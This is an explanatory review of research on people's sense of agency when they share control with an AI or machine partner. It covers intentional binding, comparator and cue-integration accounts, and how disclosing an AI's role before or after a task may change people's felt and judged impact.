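# How people's sense of impact changes when they learn that they share control with an AI

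## Sense of agency, shared control and disclosure: the basic ideas

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. A person who flips a light switch has it without thinking about it. It is harder to identify when someone or something else acts on the same object. The video game in *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) is a small example. Players steered a cart by moving and resizing two circles that attracted it, while an AI model also moved the cart to keep a pole balanced on top. Half of the players heard about the model before they began, and the rest found out in an interview afterwards. The interviewers then asked everyone whether the AI had affected their feeling of having an impact on the cart.

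The players who found out late had already finished the game, so the news could change only their idea of where the cart's movements had come from. The question is whether that idea changes how much of the result people count as their own doing. This is hard to test because an AI partner usually differs from a human partner in more than name. It may move more rigidly, take over more of the task, or be unable to step in at all, and any of these could reduce people's sense of control.

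### Feeling and judgement

The *feeling of agency* is the background experience of having caused something, present before any reflection. The *judgement of agency* is a person's considered view of whether they caused or controlled it. A player who enlarges a circle and sees the cart swing towards it has the feeling straight away and gives the judgement later, in the interview. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) uses this distinction to review research on computer interfaces. The distinction comes from a two-step account by Synofzik and colleagues (2008), in which the mind first weighs and combines several cues to produce a feeling, then reasons about who or what caused the event.

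Learning about a partner need not affect the feeling and the judgement of agency equally. The judgement draws on beliefs, context and cultural frameworks as well as on signals from the body, according to *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, while the feeling arises without deliberation. Learning that the partner is an AI should therefore mainly affect the judgement, though beliefs probably influence the feeling too. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Desantis and colleagues in which people showed a weaker implicit sense of agency over their own actions when they believed that another agent was the cause.

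### Ways of sharing control

In *shared control*, the inputs of two or more parties together determine one outcome. The other party, human or machine, is the *co-player*. In the experiment behind *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people moved a single virtual body, and the experimenters varied each person's weight in the mixture over five levels between 0% and 100%. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, gave both people equal weight. Each held a motorised arm, and the cursor sat at the midpoint between the two hand positions:

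cursor = (hand 1 + hand 2) / 2

The motors pulled each hand towards the cursor, so each person felt the other's disagreement as a force.

Two participants can have equal weight but unequal influence. In another condition of the same experiment, a program replaced the second person. It picked one of two on-screen buttons at random and then recalculated its own position many times a second so that the midpoint would travel straight to that button. If the person pulled left, the program compensated by moving further right. The person nominally still had 50% of the control, but could only slightly alter the midpoint's path and could not change which button it reached.

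Two parties can also affect each other's sense of agency without mixing their inputs. In *interfered agency*, another party could act in one's place, but the two do not act jointly. The usual example is a crowd at an emergency, where anyone could call for help and each person may hold back, assuming somebody else has called. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss turned this into a task in which participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red, and a virtual partner called Bobby might stop it first. Only one party causes each stop, so the task examines how the other's readiness to act affects the sense of agency of the person who did act.

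*Joint agency* is the sense that "we did it" rather than "I did it". A measure of personal control alone can miss it, because someone who reports little control over a shared cursor may still feel part of the pair that moved it.

### What game studies ask about

Game researchers arrived at three similar ideas by trying to explain why games are enjoyable. *Effectance* is the experience of the world responding to one's actions. Ballou, Breitsohl and Kao (2021), in *Not Very Effective*, define it as "the basic positive experience of causing effects", and Hartmann, Frey and Klimmt, in *Effectance and control as determinants of video game enjoyment*, define it as a player's perceived influence on the game. *Controllability* is the sense of being able to act freely, and *self-efficacy* is the sense of being able to reach one's goal.

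These can easily occur separately. In the cart game, a player could move the circles wherever they liked (controllability), see the cart react every time (effectance) and still lose every round. The *sense of impact* is the judgement that one's own input changed the outcome. It corresponds to effectance, and the interviewers in the cart study asked about it.

An AI can also affect one of the three while leaving the others mostly unchanged. *Changes of User Experience in an Adaptive Game* (Foffano and Thue, 2019) gives the example of *Mario Kart*, where an AI agent adjusts the difficulty to the player's ability. A player who learns of this has no reason to doubt that their steering turned the kart, but might well doubt that they won on merit. That would be a loss of self-efficacy, which a questionnaire measuring only effectance would miss. The loss would probably be unwelcome, because in *The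 pleasures of success*, a laboratory study of 213 people playing a jump-and-run game, self-efficacy accounted for much of the link between playing well and enjoying the game.

### Asking for a rating

The direct way to measure people's judgement of agency is to ask them. Le and colleagues had participants rate their control over the outcome after every trial, on a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"). Woolford and Suzuki asked once, at the end of the session, how far participants agreed with statements such as "I felt like I was intentionally pressing the button", on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.57 for moving the cursor alone, 0.24 for moving it with another person and −2.24 for moving it with the program. These differences are very large, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the label "computer", because the program also chose the button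 and dragged the person's hand there. Anyone in that position would report low agency, whatever they thought was moving their hand.

Ratings work for a task of any length, and people understand the question. Their weakness in studies of disclosure is that people can infer an answer from what they have just been told. Someone who learns that an AI was driving may lower their rating because that seems the sensible reply, even though their memory of how the game felt hasn't changed. Wording also matters, because control, intention and impact are different things. Even the standard effectance questionnaire, which was built for this purpose, has had little validation, according to Ballou and colleagues. *Not Very Effective* gives "the game responded immediately to my inputs" as an example of its 11 items. Ballou and colleagues surveyed 467 players to test whether the questionnaire could distinguish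 effectance from similar experiences.

### Intentional binding

The best-known indirect measure relies on people's tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Researchers call this *intentional binding*, or *temporal binding* if they want to leave open whether the intention matters. In the original procedure, participants watched a rotating clock hand and reported where it stood when they acted and when the effect followed. Many newer studies instead ask people to estimate the interval between action and effect in milliseconds or to reproduce it.

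Le and colleagues used reproduction. Pressing a key stopped the circle and sounded a tone, and after 600, 800 or 1000 milliseconds the circle changed colour. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as that gap had seemed to last. The score is

binding ratio = reproduced interval / actual interval

so a person who holds the bar for 728 milliseconds after a real gap of 800 scores 728 / 800 = 0.91. A lower ratio means stronger binding, which researchers read as a stronger feeling of agency. In the first of two experiments the average ratio was 0.91 when Bobby could also act, 0.98 when participants worked alone and 1.10 when they merely watched the circle stop by itself. On an 800-millisecond gap, that would be 728, 784 and 880 milliseconds. The ratings of control moved the other way, with less reported control in Bobby's company than alone, which is one reason for keeping feeling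 and judgement apart.

A ratio is informative only when compared between conditions with the same mix of gaps, because people's reproductions drift towards the middle of the range they hear. In this experiment, people reproduced the 600-millisecond gap as 740 milliseconds on average (a ratio of 1.23) and the 1000-millisecond gap as 820 (a ratio of 0.82), so the length of the gap affected the ratio more than the partner did. Le and colleagues therefore spread the three gap lengths evenly over the conditions.

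Limerick and colleagues recommended binding for research on computers because it works at the sub-second timescale of most clicks and keypresses, and because it measures degrees of agency rather than giving a yes or no, as a "me or not me" question does. They also warned that it may not suit much longer interactions. When someone steers a cart for half an hour, the effects build up continuously, so there is no distinct action and effect to time. For tasks like that, researchers mostly have to rely on ratings and interviews.

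### Does binding track intention or causality?

The main objection is that binding might have little to do with agency. Perhaps people perceive any two events as closer together in time when they take one to cause the other, and a keypress followed by a tone is just one example. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested this in virtual reality. When they matched what participants saw and heard, binding was equally strong with or without an intentional action. If that is right, a stronger binding score in one condition may show only that people perceived a stronger causal link.

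The reply, which Le and colleagues adopt, is that a matched control condition can isolate the part due to intention. When their participants only watched, the circle stopped with the same tone and turned the same green after the same gaps. The causal link between the two events was thus as similar as the experimenters could make it, yet the ratio fell from 1.10 to 0.98 when participants stopped the circle themselves. I think this answers at most part of the objection, because watching removes the finger movement as well as the intention.

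The comparison between working alone and working with Bobby is cleaner on this point, because participants pressed the key in both.

Studies have produced conflicting findings on whether intention causes binding. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce the result of Suzuki and colleagues. They found more compression when people acted than when they did not, and concluded that intention causes the effect. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) came to the opposite conclusion, arguing that earlier experiments had not separated intention from other causes of compression. The shared-cursor experiment gives the sceptics some support. For a real delay of 500 milliseconds, average estimates were 489 alone, 491 with the program and 507 with another person, although the agency ratings for the same conditions differed by almost five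 points on a scale that spans six. Yet among people paired with people, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding reflects how well a person can predict the movement, whoever the partner is.

Binding results can also depend on how participants report the intervals. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues compared typed estimates with reproduced intervals in an online experiment with 136 participants after exclusions. The difference between acting and watching depended on the method at five of the seven interval lengths. Some differences ran opposite to the expected direction, which the researchers attributed partly to a flawed watching condition. Le and colleagues also ran their study online and used only reproduction, so their binding result deserves less confidence than their ratings. Binding is best treated as tentative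 evidence about the feeling of agency, and a conflict with ratings does not show that the ratings are wrong.

### Two meanings of "perceived agency"

The phrase "perceived agency" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In research on action and control, it means how much a person feels that they caused something. In research on virtual characters, it means how strongly a person believes that a real human is controlling a character. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning. Participants interviewed virtual humans and then indicated whether a person or a computer program had been in control. The researchers did not ask participants how much control they themselves had.

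The first meaning is the one relevant to shared control. Studies of the second kind still help, because a label can hardly change a person's sense of impact unless the person believes it and keeps it in mind. These studies provide evidence about that belief but don't directly measure its effect on felt control.

Zhang and colleagues also make a distinction that applies well here. The *actual controller* is the person or program that operates the co-player, the *disclosed controller* is the one the experimenter names, and the *believed controller* is the one the participant has in mind. Experiments often make these differ on purpose. In studies by Beyer and colleagues that Le and colleagues set out to extend, the experimenters told participants that their co-player was a real person in the next room, but a program made the moves.

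People can be slow to notice such a mismatch. Denisova and Cairns (2019) point to earlier work in which players who expected a game to adapt to them became more immersed even though it did not. They note that players may be unable to check from experience whether a complex adaptation exists. The same is probably true of a partner's identity in many shared tasks, because a clumsy human and a simple program can produce much the same movements.

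People can also form beliefs about what shares control with them before anyone tells them about an AI. One player in the cart study, whose team had heard nothing about an AI, described "a cart moving by itself". That player had already noticed a second source of movement and only lacked a name for it. Learning about the AI later might change very little for someone like this.

### Before, during or after

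*Disclosure* means telling a person that an AI runs the co-player or the system they are acting on. The timing of disclosure limits what it can affect.

Disclosure before the task can affect everything that follows, including how hard people try, which movements they credit to themselves and how they explain a failure. A difference in ratings at the end may therefore come from a difference in how people played. Disclosure after the task can change only the judgement and the memory it rests on, not the play or any binding scores already recorded. This makes it the cleaner test of whether the label alone matters, though people are also most likely at that point to reason out an answer that seems to fit what they have just been told.

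Telling people during a task that they share control with an AI would let researchers compare each person's sense of control before and after disclosure, provided that the partner kept behaving in the same way. A comparison group would need to play for just as long without being told, because practice and fatigue also change how much control people feel. There is little direct evidence of this kind. Woolford and Suzuki announced the type of partner at the start of each block of trials, but the partner's behaviour changed along with the announcement. Zhang and colleagues switched the controller in the middle of a conversation without telling the participants, who were not sharing control.

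## How people judge their own share of a joint result

When the cart swings left, the player has to work out how much of the swing they caused. They know what they tried to do, they see what happened, and they may have some idea what else could have moved the cart. Psychologists have three main accounts of how people turn this evidence into a sense of agency. In the *comparator model*, people compare the feedback they predicted with the feedback they get. In *apparent mental causation*, they infer that their own thought caused the action. In *cue integration*, they combine all the clues they have and give the most weight to the most reliable. Learning that an AI shares control would affect a different part of the process in each account, so the accounts imply different effects of disclosure.

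### Comparing prediction with feedback

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, called the *efference copy*. An internal model uses this copy to predict what the person should see and feel next, and the brain compares the prediction with the actual feedback. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event, according to the review *Measuring embodiment*. If they don't, the sense of agency weakens and the person may attribute the event to something else.

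People often don't notice small mismatches between their actions and the results. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Farrer and colleagues in which people moved a cursor with a joystick and attributed the movement to another agent once it deviated from their own direction by more than 50 degrees. People might therefore mistake a partner's push for their own effort if it goes roughly where they wanted to go. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* reports a similar effect with a robotic device that helped people hold on to a slipping object. The help lowered their sense of agency, but less so when it arrived 400 or 500 milliseconds after the slip, about when they would have reacted themselves. With that timing, a few people reported high agency and did not notice the help.

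Disclosure does not change the comparator's signal. If a player enlarges a circle, expects the cart to swing left and sees it swing left, the prediction matches the result whether or not the player knows about the AI. If people's sense of agency depended only on the comparator, it would change only when the AI behaved differently. The main exception is disclosure before the task, which could change what people expect to see. A player who expects an AI to correct their mistakes may predict a different movement from the same input.

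The comparator probably explains only part of people's sense of agency. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, argue that it can explain the feeling of agency but not the judgement. They cite an experiment in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would be. When participants heard the instructions for each movement in advance, they felt a high degree of agency over the movement. They had sent no command to their own arms, so they had no detailed prediction to compare with what they saw.

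### Taking a thought for the cause

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, proposed that people infer their own agency much as they infer any other cause. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain limb is about to move, and seeing it move. If this happened repeatedly, most people would start to feel that they were moving the limb. The feeling depends on three conditions:

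- *Priority*: the thought comes shortly before the event.
- *Consistency*: the thought matches the event.
- *Exclusivity*: nothing else appears to have caused the event.

Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with a shared cursor. A student and a confederate posing as another student rested their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and the student rated how much they had personally intended each stop, from 0% to 100%. The student also heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on the object that the student had heard named.

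Students rated these forced stops as 52% intended on average, compared with 56% for the stops that the confederate left to them. They rated forced stops as more intended when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after.

The evidence for this famous result is modest. The confederate could not always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave a usable rating at each interval, and only eight did so at all four. Students also seem to have been unsure who had stopped the cursor even when the confederate was not interfering, since the rating for free stops was 56%. Still, the experiment shows how easily people can claim a partner's action as their own when both people have their hands on the same object.

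Exclusivity, the absence of other apparent causes, matters most for disclosure. People tend to give a possible cause less credit when they know of another one, which psychologists call *discounting*. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments by Wegner and Fuller in which participants answered easy yes-or-no questions on behalf of a confederate, whose fingers rested on top of theirs. Their task was to sense the confederate's unconscious muscle movements. They believed that the confederate could hear the questions too, but the confederate heard nothing. Participants answered 87% of the questions correctly, so the knowledge must have been their own, yet they credited the confederate with 37% of the influence because they had a reason to think that the confederate was contributing.

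Telling a player about an AI would undermine exclusivity in the same way. The player's intention would still come before the movement and match it, but the AI would be another possible cause. This account therefore predicts that the player would feel less agency even if the cart moved exactly as before.

Inference after the event explains the feeling of agency less well. Synofzik and colleagues object that it would come too late, because the nervous system must constantly separate the effects of its own movements from outside events. They add that crickets can make this separation, although crickets probably have no concepts for reasoning about causes.

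### Weighting cues by reliability

Cue integration combines the two approaches. When people judge the size of an object by sight and touch, they rely more on whichever sense is more precise at the time. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, suggest that people judge agency in a similar way. The basic rule gives each cue a weight according to its variance, which is how much the cue fluctuates:

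weight of a cue = (1 / its variance) / (sum of 1 / variance over all cues)

Suppose a player's motor prediction has a variance of 1 and their view of the cart has a variance of 4. The motor prediction then gets a weight of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the view gets 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. If a laggy controller raises the variance of the motor prediction to 4, each cue gets a weight of 0.5.

Moore and Fletcher then add what the person believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. With one cue from motor prediction and another from the felt position of the body, the rule is

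p(agency | both cues) ∝ p(motor cue | agency) × p(body cue | agency) × p(agency)

The last term is the *prior*, or how plausible it was that the person would be the cause before they had any evidence from the movement. Learning that an AI shares control lowers the prior. Clear evidence from the movement can still outweigh it, but when the evidence is noisy, the person's judgment depends mostly on the prior. Disclosure after the game can have the same effect if players reconsider what they remember in light of the new prior.

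Some experiments fit this account. Moore, Wegner and Haggard played participants a tone as a cue to the effect of a coming movement. The cue changed how long the gap between movement and effect seemed, more so when the movement was passive and participants had no motor prediction to rely on. Desantis and colleagues found that binding was normal when participants were unsure who had caused an outcome. Moore and Fletcher conclude that people rely on signals from the body when they are uncertain, but that a sufficiently convincing instruction may override those signals.

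They call the evidence for their framework indirect, and suggest that a better test would vary the reliability of two agency cues independently. There is also some evidence of very strong priors in a different kind of judgement, about who controls a virtual human. Zhang and colleagues found that people's views stayed anchored to the initial disclosure and interaction, with no sign of updating after control changed hands.

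### A worked example of discounting

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that a player's input moves the cart with probability 0.6 and that other causes move it independently with probability q. The cart stays still only if both fail, so

P(cart moves) = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − q)

P(input was effective, given that the cart moved) = 0.6 / P(cart moves)

A player who thinks that other causes are rare, with q = 0.1, gets 0.6 / 0.64 = 0.94. If the player then learns that an autonomous agent moves the cart with probability 0.6, the answer falls to 0.6 / 0.84 = 0.71. It falls only because the player's estimate of q has risen, since the player's input is as powerful as before.

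The size of the drop depends on the question. An input is "effective" if it would have been enough to move the cart by itself, even if the agent was also pushing. The chance that the input was the *only* effective cause falls much further than the chance that it was effective at all, from 0.54 / 0.64 = 0.84 to 0.24 / 0.84 = 0.29. Someone asked "did you have an impact?" might therefore barely change their rating after learning about the agent, while someone asked "did you do this?" changes it a lot.

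A player who has already let go of the controls and watched the cart move 60% of the time knows that q is 0.6, whatever they think the cause is. Their answer is therefore 0.71 both before and after the disclosure.

Most players will fall somewhere between these two. To see how testing changes things, suppose that people's initial assumption about q counts for as much as ten observations. Players who don't know about the agent start at 0.1, and players who do know start at 0.6. After n hands-off observations in which the cart moves 60% of the time,

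estimated q = (10 × starting value + 0.6 × n) / (10 + n)

Putting this estimate into the earlier formula gives the following probabilities that the input was effective:

| Hands-off observations | Player who does not know | Player who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Disclosure should matter less the more a person has tested their own influence. Playing for longer is not enough if the player never lets go of the controls. Such a player sees the cart move on 84% of attempts. If they assume that other causes rarely move it (q = 0.1), they will conclude that their own input works 82% of the time and was effective in 98% of the movements. Disclosure would shock them more than it would a beginner, because their long experience has made them more confident in a mistaken estimate.

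The example also assumes that the disclosure includes an accurate figure for how much the AI does. In practice people hear only that an AI is involved and have to guess its share. A player who overestimates that share could take too little credit, and testing would also help to correct this error.

### Blending two inputs

In most shared-control systems both parties act continuously, so there is no single yes-or-no event to explain. The simplest rule is a weighted average, although the cart game combines its inputs differently:

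u = (1 − a) × human input + a × machine input

Here u is the command the system carries out and a is the machine's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose the person pushes left (−1) and the machine pushes right (+1), both with strength 1. With a = 0.25 the object moves left at half strength, with a = 0.5 it stands still, and with a = 0.75 it moves right at half strength. But if both push left with strength 1, u is −1 whatever the value of a. So a person gets the movement they wanted whenever the machine agrees with them, even if the machine has all the control.

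Felt control probably depends on how much the person and the machine disagree, as well as on the machine's share of control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, propose tracking the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the robot moves. If the user commands forward motion and the machine commands equally strong sideways motion, this angle is about 18 degrees when the machine's share, a, is 0.25, 45 degrees when it is 0.5 and 72 degrees when it is 0.75. Collier and colleagues link the angle to the comparator model and expect it to capture the feeling of agency rather than the judgement of agency.

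### Robot arms

In one experiment, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a small can. They knew the robot would help, but in this part of the study they didn't know how much. Participants' ratings of control fell as the robot's share rose from 0 to 1, and the differences were clearest in the middle of the range. Performance improved as control fell, because the arm took a shorter path when the robot did more. Even when the robot's share was 1, participants kept some influence, because the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, and they set its speed.

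Collier and colleagues also asked participants to compare pairs of grasps and say in which one the robot had helped more. Most could detect a difference of 0.2 in the robot's share, but at 0.1 the majority judged the two grasps equal. People may therefore be unable to feel a machine's help when it contributes only a little, and would then know about it only if they were told.

People can regain most of their sense of control while still receiving help, so felt control need not rise in proportion to real control. *SoftNash* (2025) compared several settings for *virtual fixtures*, which are computer-generated forces that guide a person's movements. Ratings of agency averaged 2.05 out of 7 under conventional rigid guidance and 6.37 with no guidance. As the researchers softened the guidance, the average rose quickly to 5.39 and then levelled off, reaching 6.18 at the softest setting.

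Intentional binding can change in a similar way. In a mouse-pointing experiment by Coyle and colleagues, which Limerick and colleagues review, participants still showed binding with mild computer assistance but much less of it at medium and high levels. They knew that the level of assistance varied, so merely knowing about the help did not remove binding.

### Shared virtual bodies

The study behind *Virtual Co-Embodiment* provides the most detailed picture of felt control at different real shares. Twelve pairs of men each moved the right arm of a shared virtual body to touch one of four spheres. In one task each man chose his own sphere, in another the system highlighted a sphere for both, and in a third they also had to follow a set path to it. After every reach they rated their control from 1 to 7. The researchers fitted a straight line for each task, with x as the person's real share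 in per cent:

- free choice: rating = 1.77 + 0.0487x
- highlighted target: rating = 2.94 + 0.0379x
- set path: rating = 2.49 + 0.0444x

When people have half of the control, the predicted ratings are 4.2, 4.8 and 4.7. When they have none, the predicted ratings are 1.8, 2.9 and 2.5, although an accurate answer would be 1. People overestimated their control most when both partners were reaching for the same highlighted sphere. The virtual arm then went where they wanted and moved much as their own arm did, so they had little sign that somebody else was moving it. One participant reported that after an excellent performance "I wondered if it was actually me who had moved the arm".

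Both the comparator and apparent mental causation can explain this. A shared target reduced the visible distance between the real and virtual hands, and ratings of control fell as that distance grew (a correlation of about −0.84 in each task). The shared target also made the arm's movement consistent with what each person intended. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the highlighted sphere changed both the distance and the consistency with intention.

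People who generally saw events in their lives as the result of their own actions were more sensitive to changes in their real share of control. This is evidence against the idea that they simply claim more credit for everything.

*ShareYourReality* (Puttur Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) found a very different result with a similar setup. Twenty pairs shared a pair of virtual hands, with each person holding 25%, 50% or 75% of the control. Their average ratings of how in control they felt were 4.05, 3.97 and 3.96 out of 7, so people with three times as much control felt no more in control. The lines from *Virtual Co-Embodiment* predict a difference of about two points between 25% and 75%, so the narrower range of shares does not explain this result.

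The length of the trials might explain it. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, people rated single reaches of about three seconds. In *ShareYourReality*, they rated a series of up to 17 reaches, which was long enough for partners to adapt to each other and perhaps forget brief disagreements. If so, people's ratings after a long game may be a poor measure of their real share.

In both studies, people felt more in control when they had a common goal. In *ShareYourReality*, the average rating was 4.53 with a shared target and 3.45 with a free choice, though participants always did the shared-target task first. In the free-choice task, people felt less in control when their controllers vibrated each time the two partners' hands overlapped. The vibration might have reminded them of the other person, but it could equally have distracted them.

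Participants in both studies knew that they were sharing control with another person. *Virtual Co-Embodiment* therefore leaves open whether this knowledge alone changes how a shared body feels, and suggests studying the question with an autonomous agent as the partner.

### Success and felt control

People also judge their control by how well things went. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), participants used two keys to steer a dot into a square. In the assisted condition, the computer ignored wrong key presses. Participants had less real control over the dot but performed better, and they reported a stronger sense of agency. A program that quietly removes a person's mistakes can therefore raise their sense of control, even though a robot arm that takes over their path can lower it.

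*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes the help in this experiment as unnoticed, so we don't know how participants would have responded if they had known about it. Discounting predicts that they would have claimed less credit, but there is some evidence against a large effect. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that agency judgements follow performance even when people know that their performance is largely due to external factors. Collier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), who found that people credited themselves with improvements from assistance "even with knowledge of assistance". Apparently, getting the result they wanted can make up for people knowing that they were not its only cause.

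An outcome can change how much control people say they had, even when it comes too late to affect the action. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants moved a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and the target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether they succeeded. Participants felt they had been more in control of the dot when they succeeded than when they failed, although their actions were almost identical.

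Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Am I in control?*, varied both how much control people had and the feedback they received. They recruited 50 people to steer a spaceship along a winding path in trials of about five seconds, and analysed data from 48. The program added a small or large amount of random noise to the key presses. After each trial, participants saw a gain of four cents, a loss of two cents or a neutral grey circle, then rated their control from 1 to 7. They believed that the gains and losses reflected their performance, but the researchers had fixed the number of each in advance.

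People rated their control lower when there was more noise or after a loss, and higher after a gain. Losses changed the ratings more than gains did. Noise had a much larger effect than either, with a coefficient in the statistical model about 15 times that for a loss, though the estimate for noise was imprecise. Information that arrives after an action can therefore change how much control people report, but by much less than a real change in control does.

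Giersiepen and colleagues also tested a central prediction of cue integration, that feedback should matter more when the controls are noisy because people can learn less from their own movements. They expected this result, but noise and feedback affected the ratings independently. If disclosure works in the same way, it would lower people's ratings by a similar amount whether their control was clear or uncertain, and testing one's influence would offer less protection than the worked example suggests. The comparison is not exact, because participants could learn from the gains and losses how well they had done, but not what else was moving the ship.

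## What changes when the partner is labelled a machine from the start

In the experiments on shared virtual bodies, people knew their partner was a person. Obhi and Hall (2011), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, paired people with either a human or a computer to see what difference a machine makes. They hid both behind a curtain, so participants knew little about their partner except what the experimenters told them.

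Each participant tapped a touchpad whenever they liked, and a tone followed 200 milliseconds later. They believed the partner could also cause the tone by tapping first, but they caused every tone themselves. A coloured cue then gave them random feedback about who had caused it. Participants said who they thought was responsible and used a rotating clock hand to report when they had tapped or when the tone had sounded.

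Participants' answers about who caused the tone followed the cue, whichever partner they had, but intentional binding depended on the partner. They always showed binding with the human partner, even when the cue credited the partner, and showed none with the computer, even when they were convinced that they had caused the tone.

Obhi and Hall concluded that two people who act together form a new "we" identity, while working with a computer inhibits the processes behind the feeling of agency. They based the "we" identity idea partly on their companion paper about human pairs (Obhi and Hall, 2011). In that study, one person pressed a space bar to trigger a tone, and the other pressed as soon as possible afterwards. Only the first person reported a reliable feeling of responsibility for the tone, but both showed binding.

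The lack of binding with the computer is surprising because participants did the same thing with both partners. The computer's behaviour is unlikely to explain it, since participants could not see the computer and it never triggered the tone. The label is the obvious candidate, but in one version a real person also sat on the other side of the curtain, which alone might affect people.

The "we" is easier to doubt. Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* that participants always made the tap themselves and always judged the timing of their own tap. Their binding with the human partner might therefore be the binding people ordinarily show for their own actions. But then the same binding should have appeared with the computer, which makes that result harder to explain. Sahaï and colleagues suggest that the false feedback led people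 to rely more on outside information than on signals from their own movements, so that knowing the partner was a computer could disrupt their sense of agency. But participants received the same kind of feedback with the human partner, so the feedback could explain the difference only in combination with the label.

### Representing a partner's actions

One explanation for the label's effect is that people mentally simulate a human partner's actions but not a machine's. Researchers test this with the *Simon task*, in which a person presses a right-hand key for a green circle and a left-hand key for a red one. They respond faster when the green circle appears on the right, even though its position is irrelevant. If the person has only the right-hand key and ignores red circles, this advantage disappears. It returns when a second person sits beside them and takes the left-hand key, as if each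 of them had both responses in mind.

In an experiment by Sahaï and colleagues, the advantage returned with a human partner but not with a computer. Participants also estimated the delay between the partner's response and a tone. The delay seemed shorter when they shared the task with the human than when they only watched, but sharing the task with the computer made no difference. The experiment had only 15 participants, so the missing effects with the computer are weak evidence that people never represent a machine's actions.

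How a machine is described can change the result even when the machine stays the same. In an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues, which the same review covers, participants did the task next to a humanoid robot called Tombatossals. Some heard that it was an intelligent, active agent, and others that it was a passive, deterministic machine. Only the first description produced the Simon advantage. The label "machine" may therefore not have a single effect, since people seem to care whether the machine can act for itself.

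However, the Simon advantage does not clearly show that people are sharing a task with somebody. Dolk and colleagues also found it when they replaced the human partner with objects, including a rotating wheel. Anything that draws attention to the other side of the screen might produce it, and an "active" robot might draw more attention than a "passive" one.

### Does binding show a "we"?

Loehr (2022), in *The Sense of Agency in Joint Action*, distinguishes two meanings of "we", one in which partners feel that they share agency and one in which they feel that they act as a single unit. Two people carrying a sofa usually have the first feeling. Musicians who feel that nobody in particular is leading the performance might have the second, which some researchers call *we-agency*. In the strict form of we-agency, a person no longer has a separate sense of agency, only the group's.

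Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in the critical review *Sense of agency in joint action* that binding cannot establish we-agency. A person who shows binding for a partner's action might feel agency as part of a single "we", or might feel it for themselves and separately for the partner, and the binding scores would look the same in both cases. People can also show binding when they merely watch somebody act, with no joint task.

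A better test of we-agency would be whether people's sense of their own agency falls while their sense of joint agency remains. In their review, Le Besnerais and colleagues cite a study in which people made the same movements in synchrony, which should blur the line between self and other as much as anything can. Participants felt that they influenced each other, but their ratings of their own agency did not fall. Le Besnerais and colleagues recommend abandoning the idea of we-agency until there is evidence for it. They propose instead a "sense of joint agencies", in which people have separate but linked senses of agency for themselves and for their partner.

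The evidence for this tie comes largely from experiments with machines. When a computer or robot replaced the human partner, people lost binding for both their own actions and the partner's. Le Besnerais and colleagues called these findings extremely consistent in 2024, but newer results are less consistent.

Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, used a computer-controlled device whose button went down with no hand or robot arm pressing it. Participants judged when the resulting tone sounded, and they showed binding, as did a separate group who caused the tones themselves. If people show binding for a button that moves by itself, then binding for a partner's keypress is poor evidence that they feel part of a team. The result also shows that binding can still occur when a computer is in control. Participants here could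 perceive the button press, whereas Obhi and Hall's computer was hidden and did nothing perceptible.

Brain recordings in the same study suggested that people may reach similar binding in different ways. They seemed to rely partly on motor predictions for their own tones, but relied on later, more cognitive processing for the computer's tones.

### Changing the partner without changing the label

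An experiment can separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Woolford and Suzuki describe an experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues (2019) in which two people moved connected handles and could feel each other's forces. A robot sometimes replaced the partner, but participants still believed they were working with a person. Their binding was weaker with the robot, so something in how it moved must have made the difference.

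Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues did the reverse in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (2026). A person controlled a humanoid robot in both sessions, so it always moved like a human. The researchers told participants the truth in one session and said the robot was pre-programmed in the other. In both sessions, participants estimated similar delays between action and outcome for their own actions and the robot's, as they did with a human partner. Navare and colleagues conclude that humanlike movement may be enough to produce a sense of joint agency, whatever people believe about the robot's intentions.

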